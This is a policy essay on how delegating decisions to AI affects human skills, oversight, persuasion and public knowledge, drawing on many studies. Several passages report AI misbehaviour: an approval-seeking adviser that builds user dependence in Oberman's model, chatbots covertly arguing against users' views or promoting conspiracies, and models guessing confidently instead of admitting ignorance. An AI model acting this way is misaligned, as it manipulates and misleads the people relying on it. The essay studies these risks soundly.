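A government that waits too long to help displaced workers can still pay them later, but it may find it harder to take a decision back from an AI system. The people who used to make that decision may have retired or forgotten how. Delegation leads to permanent disempowerment only if people can't reverse it, so it matters how well they supervise AI and whether they could still manage without it.

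### Advice, reviewed action and unreviewed decisions

An office that pays disability benefits could use AI in three ways. A caseworker could ask it for advice and then decide the claim. The system could draft the decision and send it once a caseworker approves. Or the system could decide alone, perhaps with a formal check that almost never changes the outcome. Decisions made in this third way are unreviewed, even if a caseworker signs the letter.

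Review works only if the reviewer has enough time, knows enough to spot a mistake and can overrule the system without getting into trouble. An office can lose any of these without changing its rules. If its caseload doubles, for example, reviewers may start approving decisions without checking them carefully.

Under European law, advice can already count as a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes such a decision when it calculates a score that lenders rely heavily on.

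### What programmers hand over

The most detailed data on delegation come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software and, at the time of the study, asked users by default to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work that follow an instruction), versus 5% for new users.

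Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the tool, by watching and stepping in instead of approving every step. That is plausible, but many interruptions aren't meant to catch mistakes. In about 32% of them, users supply missing technical context or corrections, while in 17% they step in because Claude is slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users correct Claude or add context in only about 3% of turns, and nobody knows how often they should. People who distrusted the tool may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make experience seem to create more trust than it does.

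Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

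This division of work seems sensible for a computer program but is less reassuring in government, where execution can matter as much as planning. A minister might design a benefit and leave the details to AI, but those details include what counts as proof of illness and how long a claimant has to reply.

Users also needed to understand the task to direct the tool well. Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If employers stop training beginners, they will later have fewer people who can direct AI.

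All these figures come from one company that sells the product it studies and uses its own model to classify the results. The study of decisions also leaves out sessions with no user present, which are a substantial share of activity and probably the least supervised.

Anthropic has a broader sample of almost a million actions by agents that its customers built, though nearly half of these are also software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all the actions, probably an overestimate because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Programmers can test code before release and often restore the old version if it fails, but a family that loses its home after a wrongly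 refused benefit may not get the home back when the office corrects the error.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

Claude Code users approve 97% of the tool's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This could be reasonable because most requests are harmless. More worryingly, the blog Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

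The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything automatically. They seem to review better when they get a few important questions instead of hundreds of small ones.

Doctors can also defer too much to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong. On those cases, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Real systems make far fewer errors, and no patient's health was at stake, so the effect in hospitals may be much smaller.

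Training doctors to use AI may not be enough. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, yet those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Doctors follow wrong advice about as readily when they think it comes from a human expert, so part of the problem is how people respond to advice in general.

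Governments have made similar mistakes with much simpler software. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud. The agency later found that about 85% of the roughly 40,000 accusations the software made on its own were wrong. When staff had some part in the decision, 44% of about 22,600 accusations were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, but even with staff involved, the agency falsely accused almost 10,000 people. It seized wages and tax refunds from innocent people.

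Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long it can take to reverse a policy of handing decisions to an automated system. The government calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income over two-week periods and expected recipients to disprove the result, whereas staff had previously done more of the checking. The scheme unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people. The government abandoned the method in late 2019, after about four years, and later repaid around A$750 million. It could reverse the policy because the courts still worked and the old, lawful way of calculating debts was still available.

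However, reviewers don't always defer. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a computed risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed their decisions at first but then drifted back to their old habits. They had kept the authority to disagree with the score and still made release decisions themselves every day.

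### Handing over personal decisions

People also delegate decisions about their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looks for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to hand over personal actions, such as writing every message to a partner. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three at the severe level, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day.

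About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Evidence of actual harm was rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of all conversations. In 0.018%, they had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

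In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share fell below average when users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but not when they had come to believe something false. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect disempowerment, and a company that trained its models only on them might make the problem worse.

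The share of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. The data come only from Claude and cover single conversations, so they can't show whether someone becomes more dependent over several years.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a mathematical model of how that could happen. Let *ε* be the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI adviser. In each round, the adviser wins over a fraction *η* of the behaviour that is still independent, while a fraction *δ* of the existing reliance fades:

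*ε*ₙₑₓₜ = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *η* is 5% and *δ* is 1% a week. Someone who starts with no reliance on the adviser reaches 40% after about 11 weeks and 80% after a year. If the adviser then stops encouraging it, reliance takes about 69 weeks to fall back to 40%. At these rates, people become dependent much faster than they recover.

Oberman proves that an adviser rewarded for approval can gain by building people's reliance on it if the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, the adviser's best strategy builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. Limiting the adviser's influence caps part of the loss, and regularly erasing its memory removes the incentive to build reliance, but neither undoes harm already done. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans. Still, it gives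 a good reason to keep testing an AI adviser after its release, because a short test could miss a strategy that benefits the adviser only in a long relationship.

### Evidence on lost skills

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Sánchez reports that in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients might explain some of the fall.

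A Norwegian trial suggests that such a loss may be temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found them in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI, because the Polish doctors were still using it with other patients when researchers measured their unaided performance.

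But the trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the range of plausible results includes a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a polyp. That would lower the detection rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as in Poland. The doctors had also learned to work without AI before using it, and they used it for months rather than decades. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but it included only six doctors.

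An accounting company lost a skill more completely. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines how it came to depend on software that automated its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings and machines. When the company stopped using the software, its accountants could not do the task themselves, which caused major problems for clients, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*. The accounts look fine as long as the software runs, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* points out that both workers and managers can miss such a loss.

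This is only one company, and its clients could presumably find other accountants. A country whose tax offices all depended on the same system would have fewer alternatives.

### Why twenty years are different from three

Suppose that a benefits office loses 8% of its trained staff each year and doesn't replace them because AI does their work. After *t* years, it has a share of

0.92*ᵗ*

left. The table compares this with an office that trains new people each year, equal to 4% of its original staff. Both rates are illustrative, and the new people also leave at 8% a year.

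| Time since AI took over | Trained staff left without replacement | Trained staff left with some replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 78% | 89% |
| 10 years | 43% | 72% |
| 20 years | 19% | 59% |

Someone who expects superintelligence in three years could reasonably ignore the loss. But after twenty years, the office would have lost four-fifths of its trained staff, and those who remained might not have decided a claim on their own for a decade.

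Even then, the office could recover. If each trained person could train one newcomer every two years, the trained staff would grow by half each year. The office would need about two years to return to full strength from 43%, and about four years from 19%. But claimants can't wait four years for their money, so the office would have to keep using the system it wanted to replace. If the last trained person left, the office would have to borrow teachers from elsewhere, so the loss would become close to permanent only if every similar office had made the same choice.

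### When delegation is an improvement

People should sometimes hand over more decisions to AI. In a Swedish trial of over 100,000 women that Sánchez reviews, doctors with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per thousand women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading. In a smaller trial with written cases, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Requiring doctors to always make the final decision could therefore make some diagnoses worse, though written cases are much tidier than real ones.

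Courts might benefit too. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used bail records from New York City to simulate an algorithm that decides which defendants to release. They estimated that it could reduce crime by released defendants by up to 25% without jailing more people. A simulation can't show how judges or defendants would react, but the result is a reminder that human judgment is often easy to improve on.

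Some skills also aren't worth keeping. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but still control where they go because they have satellite navigation. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen argues that organisations must give up obsolete skills to benefit from automation. But Penttinen sees a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough to step in if the automation fails.

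The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s but started again in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite signals. The Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. So a country can let most people forget a skill as long as a few still practise and teach it. More people need to keep the skill if people would suffer serious harm before others could relearn it, or if reviewers need it to notice when AI is wrong.

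### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much influence people still have. Governments could measure what share of major corporate decisions AI mainly makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws have become. These figures would show broad trends, but a decision that a person approves without reading might still count as human.

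Testing the reviewers would be better. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons to check whether screeners are paying attention. A benefits office could plant a hundred known errors a year among its AI's draft decisions. If reviewers caught only 14, about the rate in the test of dangerous commands, the office would know that its review was not working. Sánchez also suggests studying how often doctors overrule AI and how well they perform without it.

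Kulveit and colleagues would also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's autonomy in some fields and tax AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value is lost to a limit, the more people gain by evading it, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. This objection is weaker in an interim as long as twenty years, when a stopgap that lasted ten would cover half the period.

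Kulveit and colleagues' longer-term ideas include faster and more representative democratic processes, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. The delegates would help people keep up with complex negotiations, but relying on them would also be a form of delegation and would need the same checks. The researchers admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment.

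### Keeping people who can do the work

The most direct remedy is to have staff decide some cases without AI. This keeps their skills alive and gives the office something to compare the system with. It also costs money. Suppose that a case takes ten times as much staff time without AI. If staff handle 5% of cases this way, the total time rises by 45%:

(0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 10) = 1.45.

At 2% of cases, it rises by 18%. A government could afford this for important decisions, such as removing a child from a family. A company in a competitive market probably wouldn't do it unless a regulator required the same of its rivals.

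### Appeals, liability and expiry dates

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can contest many fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. Such rights help only if the person who hears the appeal doesn't rely on the same system. They also require people to challenge decisions that they may not know were wrong. Australian tribunal members rejected Robodebt calculations in individual cases from 2017, yet the scheme continued for more than two years. Successful appeals should therefore trigger a review of similar cases, and a high enough failure rate should suspend the system.

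Liability can encourage careful review, but it can also punish the wrong person. As Sánchez explains, a doctor might be liable for following bad AI advice or for rejecting good advice. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. The organisation that chooses the system and sets the workload should bear most of the liability, because a reviewer with thirty seconds per case can't change either. To keep organisations from hiring people merely to sign forms, courts could ask for evidence that reviewers catch planted errors.

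Legislators could also give an agency authority to use AI for only five years at a time, but they might renew it without seriously reconsidering it. The US Congress put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act in 2001, then renewed some of those surveillance powers repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020. If an agency had lost its trained staff, legislators would have even less choice, because refusing to renew would stop the benefits.

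Renewal should therefore depend on a practical test. Before each vote, the agency would process a random sample of cases without AI and show that it could expand this work in an emergency. If it failed, legislators could grant a short extension on condition that it trained more people. Legislators would then learn about lost skills while some experienced staff were still there to teach them.

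## What AI does to public knowledge and judgment

Legislators who vote every five years on an AI system's authority, and the people who elect them, need to know how well the system works. If superintelligence were three years away, the public might make only one or two large decisions about AI. In a twenty-year interim, Americans would elect a president five times and a House of Representatives ten times, and each new government could rewrite the rules. Voters would have many chances to correct a mistake if they could still recognise one, but they would increasingly get their information from AI, including information about AI itself.

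AI could damage public judgment in four ways. It could persuade people on somebody else's behalf, state falsehoods confidently, do the thinking that people need to practise, or replace the independent sources they would use to check what it tells them.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

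| Human persuaders | Points gained over a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

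AI seems to be more persuasive than coached debaters mainly because it writes more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

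In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

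Most of AI's effect on opinions fades within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

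The operator's instructions to a model also matter a great deal. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models shifted people's opinions when researchers told them to argue for a side, but had no meaningful effect when they only provided information. So a chatbot's accidental political leanings are probably a smaller problem, for now, than a campaign or government instructing it to argue for a side.

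### From the laboratory to an election

Participants in persuasion experiments are paid to listen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested conditions closer to daily life. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

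Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. That seems right for most current uses. But a small effect could mean either that people resisted the argument or that the topic rarely came up. The chatbot also argued against each person's own view, so shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel out across a population. They wouldn't cancel out if a company pushed every user the same way. If 1% of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin between them would change by 2 points, more than the 1.5-point margin in the 2024 American popular vote.

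Evidence from the 2026 midterm elections also suggests that the hard part of AI persuasion is reaching people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign's chatbot messages replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand targeted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

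The reply rate is better evidence than the election result, because many things affect an election and the large effects in experiments come from conversations with AI rather than advertisements made with it. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). Linch (2026) agrees in a piece for Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, that this advantage probably doesn't yet carry over outside the lab, but adds that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its skill at mathematics or hacking.

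People ignore messages from campaigns, but this obstacle to persuasion could shrink over twenty years. People start conversations with their own assistants, and some already ask them about politics. Someone who asks an assistant how to vote is choosing to have the kind of conversation that moved opinion by 21 points.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An AI system can also mislead people when nobody wants it to. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and measures how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the *hallucination rate* as

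wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals to answer).

The rate is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It is 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A model that answers more questions correctly can also answer more of them wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the questions right and has a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46, so it gets 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Leaving aside partial answers, about a quarter of Fable's answers are wrong (22/90), compared with about 7% of Gemini's (4.6/63).

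Artificial Analysis's test leaves out questions that are easy for models, so errors should be much rarer in ordinary use. But the wide gap between leading models suggests that developers could do a lot to reduce guessing.

Users can't be relied on to catch the errors. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

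AI can persuade people with deliberate falsehoods as well as with the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. So false belief of this kind seems reversible, as long as someone notices it and the believer listens to the correction.

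### What students learn when AI helps

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the research on AI in schools for Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). They found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their repository, about 3%. Most of the new studies involve university students, so they offer limited guidance on children.

Students tend to learn more when AI explains material than when it does the work for them, although neither use helps consistently. In one experiment, AI helped Brazilian undergraduates finish a presentation faster, but they did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another study, American students who mostly had AI draft their essays wrote better ones with it, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it. By contrast, American students who used general chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better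 on tests they took without AI.

The design of an AI tool can matter as much as access to it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practice mathematics with or without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam that all of them took without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

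An observational study of an online mathematics platform found that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practicing text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than problems built around graphs. In supervised tests, their results on text problems got worse relative to graph problems. This suggests that they were skipping the practice, though nobody observed them doing it.

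More optimistic summaries deserve some suspicion. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pool earlier research on AI in education. All 39 found benefits, but the audit found serious flaws in this body of work. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) gives a better reason for hope. The economist David Deming read more than 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and is somewhat more optimistic than he was in January, when the few good studies available showed that AI without guidelines harmed learning.

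None of this evidence measures civic judgment directly. A student who never learns to program a loop may still recognize a bad argument about taxes. A reasonable but so far unproven worry is that both skills depend on a willingness to work through difficult problems, and that students who don't do this at school won't start as adults.

### Fewer independent sources

If people get a wrong answer from AI, they need somewhere else to check it. Suppose three newspapers each get a particular kind of fact wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. If they all rely on the same model and repeat its mistakes, all three will be wrong one time in ten, and even a careful reader won't catch the mistakes by comparing them.

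AI can make writing more alike even when it makes each piece better. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories more highly, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more alike. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, even though it left readers with less variety. It is harder to say whether the same happens to political opinions, because a story has no facts to get right and people sometimes agree because the evidence is good.

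The pressure on news publishers is easier to see. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that produced an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary only 1% of the time. If summaries caused the whole difference and appeared in a share *s* of searches, total clicks would fall by

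*s* × (15 − 8)/15, or about 47% of *s*.

Summaries appeared in 18% of searches at the time, which would mean a loss of about 8% of clicks. If they appeared in 60%, the loss would be 28%. The true effect may be smaller, because Google shows summaries more often for simple questions, where people might not have clicked on a result anyway.

When readers get an AI summary instead of clicking through to a news site, the publisher loses advertising and gains fewer subscribers. A model can summarise a report on a corrupt contract, but somebody has to obtain the contract first. AI also makes some reporting cheaper, for example by transcribing council meetings that no reporter could attend. The danger is that the savings go to the companies whose AI answers readers' questions, while publishers still pay for the reporting behind those answers.

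### Months of evidence and decades of concern

Researchers have watched these effects for much less time than a long interim would last.

| Effect | How long researchers have followed it | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Eight weeks of covert argument; up to ten months after an open conversation | Whether years of conversations add up |
| Confident error | Single tests and short conversations | Whether shared errors become accepted facts |
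| Weaker learning | Usually an immediate test, sometimes a few days to a week later | Whether people who studied with AI judge public questions worse as adults |
| Fewer independent sources | Single writing tasks and a month of searches | Whether opinions converge and original reporting disappears |

For persuasion, the answer depends on what happens to the 1.9 points that remained after about ten months. Suppose that someone has one such conversation every ten months for twenty years, 24 in all, always pushing the same way. If the remainder never fades, the total shift is about 46 points (24 × 1.9). If it keeps shrinking by the same proportion, the lasting shift never exceeds 2.2 points:

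1.9 / (1 − 1.9/12.9) ≈ 2.2.

No experiment can yet show whether AI assistants will be a harmless nuisance or transform the electorate. Outside experiments, people would also hear opposing arguments, which makes a smaller effect more likely unless one company or government controls most of the assistants.

### AI that improves public reasoning

The same abilities could make the public better informed. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that planners should ask which part of life AI will transform first, because early changes affect how well the world handles later ones. It compares three paths: an intelligence explosion might arrive in a world that AI has barely changed, AI might speed up the economy first, or it might first become part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate.

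On this last path, which Forethought calls "epistemics first", people could predict the consequences of policies much more reliably and avoid some serious mistakes. AI built into the same platforms could also mislead people on a large scale. Forethought recommends developing the helpful tools faster and finding ways to measure which ones deserve trust. It adds that only people alive before the first transformation can shape it, whereas later problems will get more attention and more help from AI.

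A long interim would give such tools time to spread. It would also give people years to compare an AI adviser's predictions with what happened, though the advisers would be weaker than Plan A's forecasters. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion very soon can object that the tools won't have time to spread, but Forethought replies that today's systems already seem close to being able to bring about important changes.

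Early trials are encouraging but mixed. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) reports a trial of 991 people in which those given an AI assistant for forecasting were roughly a quarter more accurate than those given a weaker model. An assistant that the researchers had deliberately made overconfident also helped, so it is hard to know whether people benefited from good advice or just from thinking the question over in conversation with an AI.

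Conversations with AI can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that gave people relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade them, reduced their belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. Halving the length of its messages didn't detectably weaken the effect, but forbidding it to use evidence did. This is reassuring because it suggests people were responding to reasons and not just to fluent text.

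Automated fact-checking has a poorer record. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna et al., 2024) found that an early ChatGPT model identified most false headlines correctly, but seeing its verdicts did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, people believed it less. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but somebody should test whether their users judge headlines better before a government pays for them.

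AI might also help people who disagree find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had an AI draft group statements from British participants' written opinions and revise them after criticism. People preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. These were short exercises with no power at stake. When such statements are used to decide budgets, people will try to manipulate the process, and those who lose out will ask who wrote the model's instructions.

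### Labels, audits, classrooms and newsrooms

Requiring a label on AI-generated messages is the simplest policy, and it seems to achieve the least. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages moved opinions on public policies by almost 10 points, whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert. People have a right to know when they are talking to a machine, but knowing doesn't protect them much. A campaign should also have to disclose who is paying for a chatbot and which side they have told it to argue for, since those instructions make the conversation one-sided.

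Independent audits could do more, because a few companies supply most of the models and decide which positions they will argue for. It would be hard to audit their effect on public opinion directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* in an evenly divided yes-or-no question, a simple experiment needs about

16 × 0.25 / *d*²

people in each group. For a shift of 21 points that is about 90 people, but for a shift of 1 point it is 40,000. Asking people's views beforehand reduces the number, though it would still be in the thousands for every model and every issue.

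Auditors should therefore mostly test the models themselves. They could ask the same political question on behalf of thousands of invented users and look for answers that lean one way. They could also publish how often models guess, and check whether a model will lie when an operator tells it to. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies, so refusal is technically possible. Auditors would also need to see the companies' standing instructions to their models, and to repeat their tests without warning after updates. Audits can't cover open-weight models that people run privately, so audits are most useful for popular assistants that people choose to trust.

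For schools, the evidence supports rules about how students use AI more than it supports a general ban or encouragement. Students should try a problem before they ask for help, use tools that explain and ask questions, and take regular tests without AI. Walker and colleagues note that working independently first can also temper students' trust in AI. Lessons about persuasion may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief instruction gave some protection. Nobody has followed students for years, so education ministries should introduce the rules in some schools before others and compare the students when they are adults, since a long interim would leave time to use the results.

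Independent reporting needs relatively little money. Employing 10,000 local reporters at $100,000 each would cost $1 billion a year, about $3 per American. Governments could also make AI companies pay for the reporting their answers rely on, though payments based on clicks would reward sensational stories and payments to large publishers would miss local ones. Newspapers that depend on direct government grants may hesitate to investigate ministers. Giving each resident a small yearly voucher to assign to a news organisation of their choice would prevent ministers from deciding who gets the money. Some people would choose outlets that mislead them, but they would not all choose the same one.

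## Whether one programme can serve an early and a late arrival

News vouchers or new rules for schools might take ten years to show results, so someone who expects superintelligence in three years has little reason to fund either. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so governments have to prepare for both an early and a late arrival with limited money, staff and attention.

### Ord's case for preparing for both

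In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord compared the problem to that of a town near a volcano. Some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan, because a year is too short to build defences against the lava. It should also start on those defences, or it will have wasted the time if the eruption comes late. The mayor can't pick the forecast that suits the budget. Waiting for the experts to agree doesn't work for AI either, because Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way, when only crude responses will be left.

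Ord recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because society would be least prepared for it. Governments give it far too little weight. Ord worries that people who already work on AI risk give it too much, and some of them reject any project that won't produce results within a year or two.

Slow projects lose less value than these people think. In the essay for Forethought, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, with a one in five chance of transformative AI before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. On the rough curve fitted earlier to Ord's forecast, a ten-year project would keep about 57%, so it would be worth choosing if, before that discount, it were at least 1.8 times as good as the best quick alternative. Projects like founding a research field or training students can easily be that much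 better, because their effects compound. AI governance barely existed as a field ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

Planning only for the most likely date would be a mistake. Ord calculates that, under Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance of arrival is 28% during the current presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. A plan that worked only in the next term, the most likely one, would still fail about two times in three. Ord proposes that people specialise, with some working on the evacuation plan while others build the defences.

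### How a bad interim could make superintelligence harder to manage

Interim work could also help with superintelligence itself. A government that has let AI replace most of its experts may have nobody left who can judge whether a stronger system is safe. Voters who don't trust any source of news will struggle to agree on a treaty. Countries that blame one another for years of cyberattacks will be less willing to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

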